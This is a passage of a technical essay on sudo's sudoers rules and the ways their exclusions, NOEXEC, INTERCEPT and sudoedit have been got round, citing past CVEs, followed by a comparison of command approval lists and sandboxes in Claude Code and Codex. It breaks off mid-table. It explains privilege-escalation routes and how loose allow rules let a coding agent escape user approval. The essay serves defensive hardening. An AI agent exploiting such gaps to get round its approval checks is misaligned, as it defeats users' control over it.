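The string must now be a single word of letters, digits and underscores, so it can't include an option. The exclusion can be exact because nothing can follow the name. Logins that contain a hyphen or a dot don't match, but `^[a-zA-Z0-9_][a-zA-Z0-9_.-]*$` would allow them and still reject a leading hyphen.

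Even a perfect expression would let pete gain root access through another account. The manual's sample file lets three full-time administrators, among them millert, run every command on every machine without a password. The exclusion protects only the account named `root`, so pete could change millert's password, log in as millert and run anything as root. To fix this, an administrator would have to exclude every account with broad sudo rights and update the rule whenever that group changes, or permit only the accounts that pete is supposed to look after.

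### Banning wildcards from arguments

sudo-rs, a rewrite of sudo in the programming language Rust, removed the problem by refusing wildcards in arguments altogether. In its manual, which Arch Linux also publishes, the developers call them "usually a sign of mis-configuration" in the original sudo. They give no figures for this. Published counts of errors in real sudoers files are hard to come by, perhaps because few administrators would hand over a file that lists who may do what.

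Refusing wildcards can also make a command list looser. After Ubuntu began to replace the classic sudo with sudo-rs, the user pabouk (2026) argued in *Merge from upstream "Add error messages on wildcards"* that the ban on wildcards forces administrators to permit many more variants of a command than necessary. pabouk mentions `apt`, which installs software, and `systemctl`, which controls services. Both take a subcommand as their first argument. With the classic sudo, an administrator can write `/usr/bin/systemctl restart *` to permit only the `restart` subcommand. Without wildcards, the administrator has to list each service or permit the whole program, and the latter is much less work.

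The developers of sudo-rs had already relented in February 2026 and accepted a wildcard as the final argument. pabouk wanted Ubuntu to adopt the change before a release that it would support for years, and Simon raised the request's importance to "High". The compromise works for subcommands that do little harm whatever their last argument is, but not for `apt install *`, because a package can contain scripts that run as root during installation, and the user may be able to pass their own package file as the argument.

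### Subtracting commands with an exclamation mark

Exclusions are most tempting when an administrator wants to give someone nearly everything. The manual contains this example, in which SU and SHELLS are aliases for `su` and a list of shells:

```
bill ALL = ALL, !SU, !SHELLS
```

The exclusions do not keep bill from getting a root shell. The developers explain that he can copy a shell to a different name and run the copy. Sudo checks the copy's path, which is not in SHELLS, and allows it because `ALL` matches everything. Bill could also start a shell from an editor or write a program that starts one. These restrictions are therefore "advisory at best", in the developers' words, and a site needs to back them up with its own policy. Comparing a file's contents instead of its path would not help much, because bill could change one byte of the copy.

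The same manual nevertheless includes a similar rule in its sample sudoers file, with the plain explanation that jill may run any command in `/usr/bin/` except those in SU and SHELLS:

```
jill SERVERS = /usr/bin/, !SU, !SHELLS
```

This rule is tighter than bill's, since jill can't run a copy from her home directory. But SHELLS lists `sh`, `csh`, `ksh`, `tcsh`, `rsh` and `zsh`, but not `bash`, so on a Linux system with Bash in `/usr/bin`, jill can run it as root. She can also get one of the excluded shells through `env`, as a user of restricted zsh could. If `cp` is in `/usr/bin/`, she can use it as root to put a renamed shell there. The developers admit that some of their examples are "a bit contrived", but an administrator looking for a rule to copy may never reach the warning further down the page.

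Such an exclusion can still be useful among trusted colleagues. Sudo normally logs the command that starts a root shell but not the commands run inside it. A refusal reminds a well-meaning administrator to run the commands one at a time through sudo.

Exclusions work better when the permission they modify is narrow. The rule for john permits one program with a one-word argument and excludes one word. Copying `passwd` to another name doesn't help him, because the rule doesn't permit the new name.

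### When an exclusion fails to match

As with any denylist, sudo runs an excluded command if it fails to recognise it. The option `fast_glob` shows this clearly.

When a path in a rule contains a wildcard, sudo normally calls the library function `glob`, which reads the directories to find matching files. This can be slow, especially if it has to connect to a network disk. With `fast_glob`, sudo instead uses `fnmatch`, which only compares strings and so cannot detect that `./passwd`, typed in `/usr/bin`, is the same program as `/usr/bin/passwd`. Miller (2004), in *Odd behaviour with filename wildcards*, explained that early versions also used `fnmatch` and announced that version 1.7 would switch to `glob`.

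The manual shows the effect with another of john's rules, shortened here:

```
john ALL = /usr/bin/passwd [a-zA-Z0-9]*, !/usr/bin/* root
```

John changes to `/usr/bin` and runs `sudo ./passwd root`. The permission still matches, because its path has no wildcard and sudo can identify the file. The exclusion's path has a wildcard, so sudo compares the string `./passwd` with `/usr/bin/*` and finds no match. The exclusion therefore doesn't apply, and John can change root's password. `fast_glob` is off by default, and the developers warn against using it with exclusions of this kind. Regular expressions for a program's path have the same weakness, since sudo also compares them with strings, and the developers strongly discourage negating them. Expressions that describe only the arguments are unaffected.

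Exclusions have also failed because of bugs. In the late 1990s a Lucent employee, osiris, reported that sudo 1.5.2 and 1.5.3 on MP-RAS, an NCR version of Unix, let users run commands that sudoers explicitly forbade. osiris published the bug after getting no answer from the developers.

### Digests and the moment between check and execution

A path says where a program is, not what it contains. Since version 1.8.7, sudoers has allowed an administrator to put a digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, in front of the path. The sample file uses one for a backup script in a directory that the operator can write to:

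```
sha224:0GomF8mNN3wlDt1HD9XldjJ3SNgpFdbjO1+NsQ== /home/operator/bin/start_backups
```

If the operator edits or replaces the script, its digest no longer matches and sudo refuses to run it. This relaxes Miller's advice never to let users run a file through sudo if they can modify it. However, someone has to update the rule after every legitimate change to the file before the command will work again.

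Sudo has to compute the digest before it runs the program, and the user may be able to change the file in between. How serious this is depends on what the user can write to:

- If the user can write only to the directory, they can delete the file and put another one there under the same name. On systems with the call `fexecve`, sudo can run the file it has already opened and checked, whatever the name now refers to. Without that call, the replacement may run as root.
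- If the user can write to the file itself, `fexecve` doesn't help, because the contents of the opened file can change.

Either way, the user has to act within a very short time, but a user who may run the command as often as they like can keep trying. The digest also covers only the file itself, not the configuration files or libraries that the program reads, which rssh's users had used to get around its restrictions.

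The same gap exists without digests when a rule uses `fast_glob` or a regular expression for the path. The rule then doesn't give sudo an exact path to run, so sudo must use the one the user supplied, which can point to a different file after the check.

### Flaws in sudo's own check

In the cases so far, sudo worked as its manual describes and the rules were at fault, but sometimes sudo's check itself has been wrong. The "as whom" part of the rule `millert ALL = (lp : operator) /usr/bin/lpq` should let millert run the command as the user lp, optionally with the group operator. But if millert named both a user and a group, versions 1.7.0 to 1.7.4p3 accepted any user as long as the group was permitted, according to Sudo's *Flaw in Runas group matching*.

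A later flaw defeated an exclusion of root. Miller (2019), in *Sudo*, gives this rule, which lets bob run `vi` as anyone except root:

```
myhost bob = (ALL, !root) /usr/bin/vi
```

Sudo lets a caller choose the target user by number as well as by name. Joe Vennix of Apple found that bob could request user ID −1, or its unsigned equivalent, 4294967295. No user has that ID, but sudo allowed it under `ALL` because it was not root's. Sudo then tried to switch to user −1. The system calls for switching users interpret −1 as an instruction to leave the user ID unchanged. Sudo was already running as root, so `vi` ran as root too.

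The log recorded the target user as 4294967295, which would have misled anyone searching it for commands run as root. Miller fixed the flaw in version 1.8.28. The policy code and the kernel interpreted −1 differently, but this affected only rules with `ALL` in the "as whom" part. A rule that named the permitted users, instead of starting from everyone, was safe because −1 was not among them.

The flaw that Miller announced in June 2025 did not depend on the sudoers rules. Since version 1.9.3, sudo had been able to run a command inside a `chroot` directory, and its `-R` option let the caller choose that directory if the sudoers file allowed it. Miller (2025) explains in *CVE-2025-32463* that, from version 1.9.14, sudo entered the chosen directory to look up the command's path while it was still evaluating sudoers, before it had determined whether the caller was allowed to use `-R`.

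Sudo still had root's rights at that point. A user could place their own `/etc/nsswitch.conf` inside the chosen directory. On many Unix systems this file lists where programs look up users and groups, and the C library loads code to consult each source. Sudo could therefore load a library of the user's choosing and run its code as root. Stratascale (2025), the company whose researcher Rich Mirch found the flaw, wrote that any local user could exploit it, even one with no sudo rules. CSA Singapore's *Active Exploitation of CVE-2025-32463 in the Sudo Command-line Utility* later warned that attackers were reportedly doing so.

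An earlier advisory from the Sudo project described a memory error in rules that set a `chroot` directory, which only someone covered by such a rule could trigger. After the 2025 flaw, Miller reversed the change in version 1.9.17p1 and marked the whole feature for removal. He wrote that supporting a directory chosen by the user was "error-prone" because of how sudo resolves commands, and that few people seemed to use it.

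## NOEXEC, INTERCEPT and sudoedit: limiting what a permitted program does

A sudoers rule governs how a program starts. Even if the rule is perfect and sudo applies it correctly, the program runs as root, and the administrator still has to worry about what it does. In the manual that Arch Linux publishes, sudo's developers write that a program, once sudo has executed it, "is free to do whatever it pleases", including running other programs. Shells, editors, pagers, mail programs and terminal programs commonly have shell escapes, and by default sudo neither checks nor logs the commands run through them.

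The developers describe four responses:

| Response | What the administrator does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| restrict | permits only programs that cannot run arbitrary commands | so many programs have shell escapes that this is often unworkable |
| intercept | has sudo check every further command against sudoers | some programs do not work properly this way |
| log | has sudo record the further commands | it blocks nothing |
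| noexec | stops the program from starting any other | it also blocks harmless helper programs |

In 1988 De Bra had recommended restricting users to harmless programs, and he too found that hardly any useful set of them was left. The other three responses let an administrator permit an editor or a pager and then limit or watch it while it runs. Sudo gained noexec in 2004, and interception and the logging of further commands in 2021.

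### Stopping a program from starting others

In May 2004 Miller (2004), in *sudo 1.6.8 beta 1 is now available*, announced a flag that would disable a program's ability to execute other programs. The finished version followed on 20 August with the tag NOEXEC. The manual gives this example:

```
aaron shanty = NOEXEC: /usr/bin/more, /usr/bin/vi
```

On the machine shanty, aaron may run the pager `more` and the editor `vi` as root, but neither can start another program. Like `NOPASSWD`, the `NOEXEC` tag applies to later commands in the entry until `EXEC` cancels it. An administrator can also turn noexec on for a whole group of commands, as the manual's sample file does for three pagers, including `less`. This prevents jill, who may run nearly everything in `/usr/bin/`, from opening a root shell from `less`. She can still open one from `vi`, which is not in the group.

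On most systems sudo implements NOEXEC by preloading a library. A typical program does not contain its own code for starting other programs. It calls functions such as `execve()` in the C library, a shared file of code that the dynamic loader connects to the program at startup. If the environment variable LD_PRELOAD names another library, the loader takes that one first, and its functions replace those of the same name in the C library. Restricted zsh blocked this variable, whereas sudo sets it for the administrator's benefit. If aaron runs `sudo vi notes` and then types `:!ls`, the following happens:

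1. Sudo finds the rule, sets LD_PRELOAD to the path of its own library, `sudo_noexec.so`, and starts `vi` as root.
2. The loader connects `vi` to the functions in `sudo_noexec.so`.
3. `vi` tries to start a shell for `:!ls` and calls one of these functions.
4. The function returns an error without doing anything, so no shell starts.

aaron can't interfere by setting LD_PRELOAD beforehand. Sudo is a set-user-ID program, and on most systems the loader removes such variables before sudo even begins to run.

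In *Sudo version 1.6.8 now available*, Miller (2004) announced the NOEXEC tag and warned that it had no effect on static binaries, which contain their own copies of the library functions they need. The loader has no libraries to link to these programs, so it never loads the preloaded library. Programs written in Go are often static. The tag also has no effect on a program that skips the C library and makes the exec system call directly.

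### How the list of blocked functions grew

Sudo's library can only block the functions it replaces. Its developers at first replaced the `exec` family of functions, assuming that higher-level functions such as `system()` and `popen()` would call the replacements. On Linux they did not, because the GNU C library uses private names when one of its functions calls another, according to the Sudo project's advisory on the flaw (CVE-2016-7032). A program that used `system()` could therefore start a shell despite NOEXEC.

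The resulting shell could not run external commands, because it was a separate program that also loaded `sudo_noexec.so` and called `execve()` by its public name. It still had its built-in commands and redirection. The two men at Bell Labs in Schwartz's story had worked with less, since their shell did not allow output redirection. This shell also ran as root, and the project warned that a malicious user might be able to modify system files, including sudoers.

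The flaw affected every version from 1.6.8, the first with NOEXEC, to 1.8.14p3. In 1.8.15 the developers replaced `system()` and `popen()` directly. Programmers had long known that these two functions start a shell. */bin/sh* (Coopersmith, 2025) quotes a 1984 Bell Labs report by James Allen, which advised authors of set-user-ID programs never to call either function because they can run shells that the programmer did not intend.

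Florian Weimer, who had reported this gap, then reported another in `wordexp()`, a function that expands a string roughly as a shell would, for example by replacing a wildcard with file names. It can also run a command and insert the output, unless the programmer passes the WRDE_NOCMD flag. The Sudo project's advisory on CVE-2016-7076 lists versions 1.6.8 through 1.8.18 as affected. FreeBSD's *sudo -- Potential bypass of sudo_noexec.so via wordexp()* (2016) dates the discovery to 28 October 2016, by which time the gap had existed for twelve years. Since version 1.8.18p1, sudo's library adds the flag to every call, so programs can still use `wordexp()` for harmless expansions.

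The current manual lists sixteen functions that noexec can block. C library developers who add another way to start programs may unknowingly create a gap in that protection, much as a new Bash feature can undo Bash's restricted mode.

Seth Arnold, commenting on the `system()` flaw in Canonical's *CVE-2016-7032* (2017), rated it negligible because noexec seemed to him "doomed to failure in the general case", since it does nothing about programs that make system calls directly or avoid the standard C library, or about memory errors that let a user take control of the permitted program. He recommended having the kernel refuse the system calls `execve` and `execveat`. The Red Hat report that Seifried (2016) opened, *CVE-2016-7032 sudo*, rated the flaw medium.

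Sudo's developers had already started to do this on Linux, at Weimer's suggestion. The fix for `wordexp()` also included a filter based on seccomp, a Linux kernel feature that lets a process give up system calls. The kernel checks the filter at each call, and the process can't remove it later. The many library functions that start programs all use one of a few system calls, so the filter covers functions that nobody has put on a list.

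It may not cover static binaries, however. A filter that refuses `execve` has to take effect after the permitted program has started, or it would block that program too. If the preloaded library installs the filter at that point, the filter never applies to a static program. The manual advises anyone unsure whether noexec works on their system to turn it on and try a shell escape, and an administrator should do this for each permitted program.

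On Solaris 10 and later, sudo does not need the preloaded library. Solaris divides what a process may do into separate privileges, and starting another program is one of them. Sudo runs the command without that privilege, so the kernel blocks it from starting other programs.

### What NOEXEC leaves open and what it breaks

Even if NOEXEC blocks every new program, aaron still has an editor that runs as root. Of the four features of `vi` that worried John Palmer, NOEXEC removes only the shell escapes. aaron can still read in the file with the password hashes, or edit sudoers to let himself run any command. Adding a file name to the rule would not help, because he could switch to another file inside the editor. For this reason, Arch Linux warns that restricting shell escapes is not a complete fix, and recommends `sudoedit` for editors instead.

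NOEXEC is more useful when the permitted program is a pager. The user aaron can still use `more` to read every file on the machine, which is already a problem, but he can't change any of them or start a root shell.

The tag also breaks programs that depend on others, because it blocks helper programs as well as shells. In `vi`, aaron can no longer pass a paragraph through `sort`. A shell script under NOEXEC starts normally but can only use the shell's built-in commands, so most scripts will fail at the first line that calls `cp` or `grep`. Tools that install or build software by running other tools will fail in the same way. Administrators therefore can't simply turn on the sudo setting that applies noexec to everything.

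For these cases an administrator may prefer to limit which files the program can touch. According to the Sudo project's notes, version 1.9.11 added a rule option, `APPARMOR_PROFILE`, which runs the command under a named profile of AppArmor, a Linux security module. The kernel enforces the profile, which limits, among other things, the files a program may read, write or execute. Arnold had suggested AppArmor as an alternative to NOEXEC. Writing a profile for a large program can take much longer than writing a sudoers rule.

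### Checking every further command

Version 1.9.8, of September 2021, introduced a less drastic tag than NOEXEC. With INTERCEPT, a permitted program may start other programs, but sudo first checks each one against sudoers as if the user had typed `sudo` in front of it. Miller (2021), in *sudo 1.9.8p1 released*, gave its main purpose as restricting root shells that users start through sudo. His example, with the first line shortened, is:

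```
Cmnd_Alias SHELLS = /bin/bash, /bin/sh, /bin/csh
chuck ALL = INTERCEPT: SHELLS
```

chuck can now start a root shell, but every external command that he types there must match one of his sudoers rules. If this is his only rule, he can run nothing in that shell except its built-in commands and the listed shells, so the administrator has to add each program he needs. In the manual's own example, `chuck research = INTERCEPT: ALL`, the reverse is true. `ALL` matches everything, so the check refuses almost nothing, and the gain is mostly that sudo logs what chuck does.

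INTERCEPT is more useful with a rule like bill's, which allows everything except `su` and a list of shells. If he starts an editor in intercept mode and types `:!sh`, sudo refuses the shell. He could still run a renamed copy of the shell, but sudo would keep checking and logging the commands he runs from it.

Sudo can intercept commands in two ways. The original, `dso`, preloads a library as NOEXEC does, but the library's functions request a decision from the main sudo process instead of always returning an error. The second, `trace`, has been available on Linux since June 2022 and uses `ptrace`, the system call that debuggers use to stop another process and read its memory. A seccomp filter makes the kernel pause the program at each `execve`, and sudo checks the requested path and arguments against sudoers before the call goes ahead. According to Sudo (2022), the project's blog, anything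 that calls `execve` triggers this check, including static binaries and 32-bit programs on a 64-bit kernel. Sudo uses `trace` by default where the system supports it.

| | `dso` | `trace` |
|---|---|---|
| Available since | 1.9.8 | 1.9.11 |
| Systems | most that support LD_PRELOAD or an equivalent | Linux with seccomp filters |
| Static binaries | misses them | checks them |
| Set-user-ID programs | refuses them by default | allows them by default, after the check |
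| Known gaps | functions outside its list | the `execveat` system call and functions that use it |
| Programs that cannot work | set-user-ID programs, unless the administrator allows them | debuggers and system call tracers |

In `dso` mode, sudo refuses to run set-user-ID programs because the loader ignores LD_PRELOAD when it starts one, so everything the program did afterwards would go unchecked. `passwd` is normally a set-user-ID program, so an administrator can't change a password from a root shell in this mode without changing a setting.

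The developers again had to extend their list of functions. They added `execv()` during the beta, according to the Sudo project's notes for the third beta. Miller's September 2021 announcement listed seven functions. The current manual lists eight, half as many as for noexec, now including `system()`. The list omits `popen()` and `posix_spawn()`, so a program that uses these may start a command that `dso` does not check.

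### A command that changes after the check

INTERCEPT has a race condition that NOEXEC avoids by refusing every attempt to run another command. When a program makes a system call to run a command, the path and arguments are in that program's memory. Sudo reads and approves them there, and the kernel reads them again when the call continues. Another part of the program may overwrite them between the two reads, so that sudo approves `ls` and the kernel runs something else. To exploit this, the user must be able to run a program written for the purpose, which a rule with `ALL` allows.

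In July 2022, *sudo changeset 14127:5e7b1828dbb0* (Miller, 2022) added a second check to `trace`. The kernel now stops the process after `execve` has replaced the old program but before the new one has executed anything. The old program is gone by then, so it can't change its request. Sudo reads the new program's path, arguments and environment, compares them with what it approved, and kills the process if they differ. Scripts need special treatment because the path is then that of the interpreter. On Linux, an interpreter can itself be a script with its own interpreter, up to four levels deep.

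Sudo 1.9.12 added the verification that October and enables it by default (Miller 2022, *sudo 1.9.12 released*). The verification is not available for `dso`, so the race remains on systems other than Linux. It is also incompatible with programs that call `chroot`, because the same file then has a different path and sudo kills legitimate commands.

The verification also killed or broke other legitimate commands. By convention, a program that starts a login shell puts a hyphen before the shell's name in argument 0. Sudo treated the mismatch as tampering, so before version 1.9.14 it killed commands such as `sudo su -` in intercept mode. Another bug, fixed only in 1.9.17p2, made sudo abort on some Linux systems when a single argument or environment variable was longer than about 4,096 bytes. In September 2023, *sudo changeset 15092:9c93f9315924* (Miller, 2023) added a note to the manual on potential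 problems with interception. The manual also mentions delays in scripts that run many commands, since sudo checks each one.

Those limitations can be fixed. A bigger one is that sudo can intercept a command only when the program makes a system call to start it, and commands built into the shell run without one. In an intercepted root shell, a user can use the built-in `echo` with a redirection to append a line to any file, including sudoers, and sudo won't check it. The developers say that interception can't restrict reading or writing sensitive files from within a shell. Miller's main purpose for the feature was to restrict root shells, but a shell is where a user can do the most without starting another program. INTERCEPT can therefore hold a cooperative administrator to a list of commands, but it can't stop someone in a root shell from editing sudoers to get around the list.

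### Recording what happens instead

The `log_subcmds` setting, also added in 1.9.8, makes sudo log the commands that a permitted program runs, without checking them against the policy. Previously, a log might show only that an administrator had run `vi`, not whether they had edited a file or started other programs from it (Sudo, 2021). With the setting on, the log has an entry for each program that starts, including those that a shell runs from its startup files. Sudo's beta notes describe the setting as intercept mode without the validation. It uses the same mechanism, so it has the same gaps, such as missing the shell's built-in commands.

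Recording the session fills some of these gaps. With `log_output`, sudo stores what appears on the terminal, which normally includes the commands the user types, built-in or not. `sudoreplay` can play the session back. If both settings are on, each logged command has a time offset, so a reviewer can jump to the moment it ran. Recording the user's input as well is riskier because the log may then contain passwords in plain text.

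Root can alter the local logs. Since version 1.9, sudo can send its logs to another machine, so a user who becomes root on the first machine can't erase entries that have already arrived. For colleagues the administrator basically trusts, remote logs may be more useful than a restriction that some built-in command can get around.

### An editor without root's rights

Miller released `sudoedit` together with NOEXEC in 2004. He wrote in the beta announcement that it would let administrators give users edit access "without worrying about them starting a shell". Instead of limiting an editor that runs as root, he arranged for the editor never to run as root. A rule names the file:

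```
operator ALL = sudoedit /etc/motd
```

`/etc/motd` contains the message that users see when they log in. `sudoedit` is part of sudo itself, so the rule gives no path for it. When operator types `sudoedit /etc/motd`, sudo proceeds as follows:

1. It checks that sudoers lets operator edit this file.
2. It makes a temporary copy that operator can edit.
3. It starts the editor of operator's choice on the copy, with operator's own rights and environment.
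4. When the editor exits, sudo replaces the contents of `/etc/motd` with those of the copy.

Fred Buck's `rvi` had also run the editor with the user's own rights, but only on files the user was already allowed to write. With `sudoedit`, the editor never touches the real file, and the user needs only the sudoers rule to edit it. `sudoedit` doesn't need a `chroot` either. If operator starts a shell from the editor, it is the same shell operator gets at login.

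| What a user does in `vi` | Under NOEXEC | Under INTERCEPT | With `sudoedit` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a shell or another command | blocked | as root, if sudoers permits it | with the user's own rights |
| Read or write another file | any file, as root | any file, as root | only files open to the user anyway |

The worst that operator can do is put arbitrary text into `/etc/motd`. But a similar rule for a file of commands that root runs at night would amount to full root access, whichever editor the user chooses. Wildcards are a little safer in `sudoedit` rules than in other rules, because they don't match slashes in `sudoedit` arguments.

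### Where `sudoedit` went wrong

The code that copies the file out and back still runs as root, and its flaws have involved which file it opens. Less than four weeks after the release, Miller fixed a flaw that could let a malicious user read files they should not have been able to read (*Sudo version 1.6.8p1 now available*, 2004). He changed `sudoedit` to reopen the temporary file with the user's rights and to accept only regular files. Presumably a user could replace the temporary copy with a symbolic link to a secret file, which sudo would then read as root.

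Links at the other end caused trouble for longer. Suppose a rule lets someone edit a page in a directory that they can write to. They can delete the page and put a symbolic link of the same name in its place, and `sudoedit` would then open whatever the link points to. Arch Linux advises administrators never to grant `sudoedit` for a file in a directory that the user can write to. Sudo's developers also made the program stricter in two steps:

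- Since version 1.8.15, `sudoedit` refuses to open a symbolic link unless the administrator allows it, either generally or for one rule with the tag `FOLLOW`. The same version introduced a check on whether the user can write to any directory along the path, but this check suffered from a race condition.
- Since version 1.8.16, `sudoedit` also refuses to follow links in the middle of a path if they are in a directory that the user can write to, and it won't edit a file in such a directory.

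The advice still matters, because an administrator can switch these checks off and older versions don't have them.

The most serious flaw, CVE-2023-22809, came from letting users choose their editor. `sudoedit` reads the environment variables SUDO_EDITOR, VISUAL and EDITOR, whose values may include options for the editor. Sudo combined the words of the chosen value and the names of the permitted files into a single list, using `--` to mark where the file names began. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2023-22809* (2023), if the value itself contained `--`, sudo treated the words after it as further files to edit. Sudo had checked the user's request against sudoers, but not these additional files. Cleaton found a similar mistake in rssh, which also got the position of a `--` wrong.

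The user needed permission to edit at least one file through `sudoedit`. Someone like operator, whom the administrator had allowed to edit a login message, could then change any file on the system as root and so gain full control. CSA Singapore's *Vulnerability Affecting Sudoedit* (2023) lists versions 1.8.0 to 1.9.12p1 as affected. Miller published the fix on 18 January 2023 (*sudo 1.9.12p2 released*, 2023).

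For administrators who could not update at once, Red Hat's *CVE-2023-22809* suggested a line in sudoers that deletes the three variables before `sudoedit` can read them:

```
Defaults!sudoedit env_delete+="SUDO_EDITOR VISUAL EDITOR"
```

Sudo then falls back on the editors the administrator has configured. Users can no longer choose their editor, but it still runs with their own privileges, so the administrator doesn't have to find an editor without a shell escape.

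## Approval lists in coding agents

An administrator writes a sudoers file in advance, for other people. A coding agent's approval list mostly grows while the agent works, and the person who adds to it is usually the one whose files are at risk. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both keep such lists, but they differ in what they compare against the list and in how they treat unlisted commands.

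### How a rule gets on the list

In Manual mode, Claude Code reads files without asking, but it asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command, unless the command is in a built-in read-only set. If the model proposes `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests, the user can refuse, allow the command once, or allow it and stop further prompts for commands matching `npm test *`. Some prompts also offer auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews commands in the user's place.

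When a user tells Claude Code to stop asking about `npm test`, the asterisk in the resulting rule permits the command with any arguments, not just the version on the screen. The user can see this because Claude Code offers the option only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. Claude Code normally saves the rule in a settings file at the root of the project's Git repository and applies it to every later session there. Approval of a file edit lasts only until the session ends.

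Codex saves an approved command in `~/.codex/rules/default.rules`, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. That file is in the user's home directory, so the rule should apply to all the user's projects. Codex may also draft the rule when it asks for permission, and OpenAI advises users to review the suggestion carefully. A user who skips this review may accept a rule written by the agent it restricts.

Users can also write rules by hand, and a project's repository can include its own. Claude Code ignores a repository's allow rules until the user confirms that they trust the folder, but it applies deny and ask rules immediately because those only add restrictions. Codex loads no rules from a project until the user trusts that project. An employer can set rules for both agents that users can't override.

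AT&T's `rsh` depended on users being unable to edit their own `.profile`, and an agent's settings need similar protection from the agent. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a default sandbox in which Codex can write to most of the project, but the project's `.codex` directory is read-only. Claude Code likewise treats its `.claude` directory as a protected path.

### Claude Code compares text

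A rule for shell commands has the form `Bash(...)`, with a command or a pattern in the parentheses. Without an asterisk, the rule matches one exact command. An asterisk stands for any text, including spaces, as it does in the command arguments of a sudoers rule. `Bash(git log *)` permits every `git log` command, and `Bash(git *)` permits everything Git can do. With a space before the last asterisk, `Bash(ls *)` covers `ls` with or without arguments. Without the space, `Bash(ls*)` also covers `lsof`, a different program that lists open files.

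The words before the first asterisk mostly determine what a rule permits, so Anthropic advises users to put the asterisk after the subcommand. Its earlier examples were looser. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* included `Bash(git * main)` in a sample configuration to permit commands such as `git merge main`. Claude Code now warns at startup about allow rules like this. The asterisk also matches any options before the subcommand, and one such option makes Git run another program. The same sample included `Bash(* --version)`, in which the asterisk stands for the program.

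Claude Code splits a command line at operators such as `&&` and runs it without a prompt only if its rules or its set of read-only commands cover every part. If the user approves `git status && npm test` and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule for `npm test` alone, because `git status` is already in the read-only set. Deny and ask rules also apply to commands nested inside a loop or a substitution.

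Before comparing a command with its rules, Claude Code removes a fixed set of wrappers, such as `timeout`, which stops a program after a given time. A rule for `npm test *` therefore also covers `timeout 30 npm test`. Claude Code does not remove tools such as `docker exec` or `devbox run`, which run a given command in a prepared environment, so `Bash(devbox run *)` permits any command, much as permitting `env` did in a restricted zsh. Anthropic tells users to include the inner command in the rule, as in `Bash(devbox run npm test)`.

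Claude Code handles variables set at the start of a command more strictly in allow rules than in deny rules. An allow rule for `npm test *` matches `NODE_ENV=test npm test` because Claude Code treats `NODE_ENV` as safe, but the rule doesn't match if the command starts with an unfamiliar variable. A deny rule matches whatever variable comes first. If Claude Code misjudges a variable, the user should therefore see an unnecessary prompt, and the deny rule should still apply.

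The built-in read-only set includes `ls`, `cat`, `grep` and `find`. Users can't remove commands from it, but they can add ask or deny rules for them. Anthropic has had to attach many exceptions, most of them for features that let a harmless-looking command do more than read:

- `ps`, which lists running processes, brings up a prompt if its arguments could make it print environment variables.
- `file`, which identifies file types, does so if an option would make it open further files.
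- `cd` followed by `git` does so if the directory changes, because Git can run scripts stored in the new directory.
- Setting PATH or IFS does so even if the rest of the line only reads.
- `find` does so if it would delete files or run commands, and a general rule for `find *` does not override this.
- Any line longer than 10,000 characters does so, because it exceeds what Claude Code can analyse.

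Claude Code treats a redirection as file access. For `npm test > results.txt`, it checks the output file against the user's rules for editing files, regardless of the rule for `npm test`. Since version 2.1.257 it has also checked input redirection, which neither AT&T's `rsh` nor restricted Bash ever blocked. Version 2.1.269 extended the check to files written through `tee`, which copies its input to a file.

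### Codex compares separate words

A Codex rule lists the words with which a command must begin. This one concerns `gh`, the command-line program of the code-hosting site GitHub:

```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]],
    decision = "prompt",
)
```

The third word may be `view` or `list`, and any words may follow, though the rule has no wildcard. Because the words must come first and in this order, the rule doesn't match `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, where an option comes before `view`. Codex would treat that command as if the rule didn't exist.

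A rule's decision can be `allow`, `prompt` or `forbidden`, and the strictest applies if several rules match. If the author leaves it out, Codex defaults to `allow`, which is risky for someone who meant to add a restriction. Authors can also include examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks them when it loads the file. A test like this could have helped the administrator who wrote the sudoers rule for reading one log, if they had thought to try a second file name.

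Codex splits a shell script that is a simple chain of commands, such as `git add . && rm -rf /`, and checks each command against its rules separately, so permission for `git add` does not extend to `rm -rf /`. If the script contains a redirection, loop, variable or wildcard, Codex does not split it and instead compares the rules with the shell call as a whole.

Not splitting the script is cautious for allow rules, because a rule for `git add` does not match a call to `bash`. It weakens `forbidden` rules, though, because a rule that names a program in the script won't match the call either. With the default settings, the script then runs in the sandbox, and a request to leave the sandbox should bring up a prompt instead of a refusal.

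The following table shows how an allow rule for `npm test` works in each agent, as far as the documented rules determine it:

| Command line | Claude Code, `Bash(npm test *)` | Codex, `["npm", "test"]` |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | covers it | covers it |
| `npm test -- --watch` | covers it | covers it |
| `timeout 30 npm test` | covers it | does not |
| `NODE_ENV=test npm test` | covers it | does not |
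| `npm test && npm publish` | covers the first command only | covers the first command only |
| `npm test > results.txt` | covers it, but checks the file separately | does not |

Claude Code's rule follows the user's intention more closely here because Anthropic wrote code to recognise wrappers, variables and redirections. Any mistake in that code could permit something the user did not mean to allow. Codex needs less code because it stops analysing a command sooner.

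### When no rule matches

OpenAI can give up early because Codex's rules have a narrower purpose. An `allow` rule lets a command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. By default, Codex runs commands inside a sandbox that allows writing only to the project and temporary directories and blocks network access. Within those limits, an ordinary command needs no rule. Codex asks for approval when a command needs more access, for example to download a package.

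By default, Codex recommends these settings for folders under version control, where a user can usually recover earlier versions of a file. For other folders, it recommends a read-only mode, in which it asks before editing files or running commands.

In Claude Code, the result for a command that matches no rule depends mainly on the permission mode:

| Mode | A shell command that no rule mentions |
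|---|---|
| Manual | asks the user, unless the command is in the read-only set |
| `acceptEdits` | the same, but also runs common file commands such as `mkdir` and `mv` within the project |
| `auto` | leaves the decision to the classifier |
| `dontAsk` | refuses, unless the command is in the read-only set |
| `bypassPermissions` | runs it |

Only `dontAsk` refuses unlisted commands outright, as sudo does. In Manual mode, the list determines which commands need the user's approval to run. Anthropic recommends `bypassPermissions` only for isolated environments such as containers.

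OpenAI's *Sandbox* also describes an `untrusted` policy, under which Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. This was Codex's closest equivalent to Manual mode in Claude Code. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reported at the end of August that OpenAI had retired the policy, which would leave Codex relying more heavily on the sandbox. Vaughan also reported the removal of `--full-auto`, a flag many people had used in scripts because it was the easiest way to run Codex automatically.

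The two designs compare as follows:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
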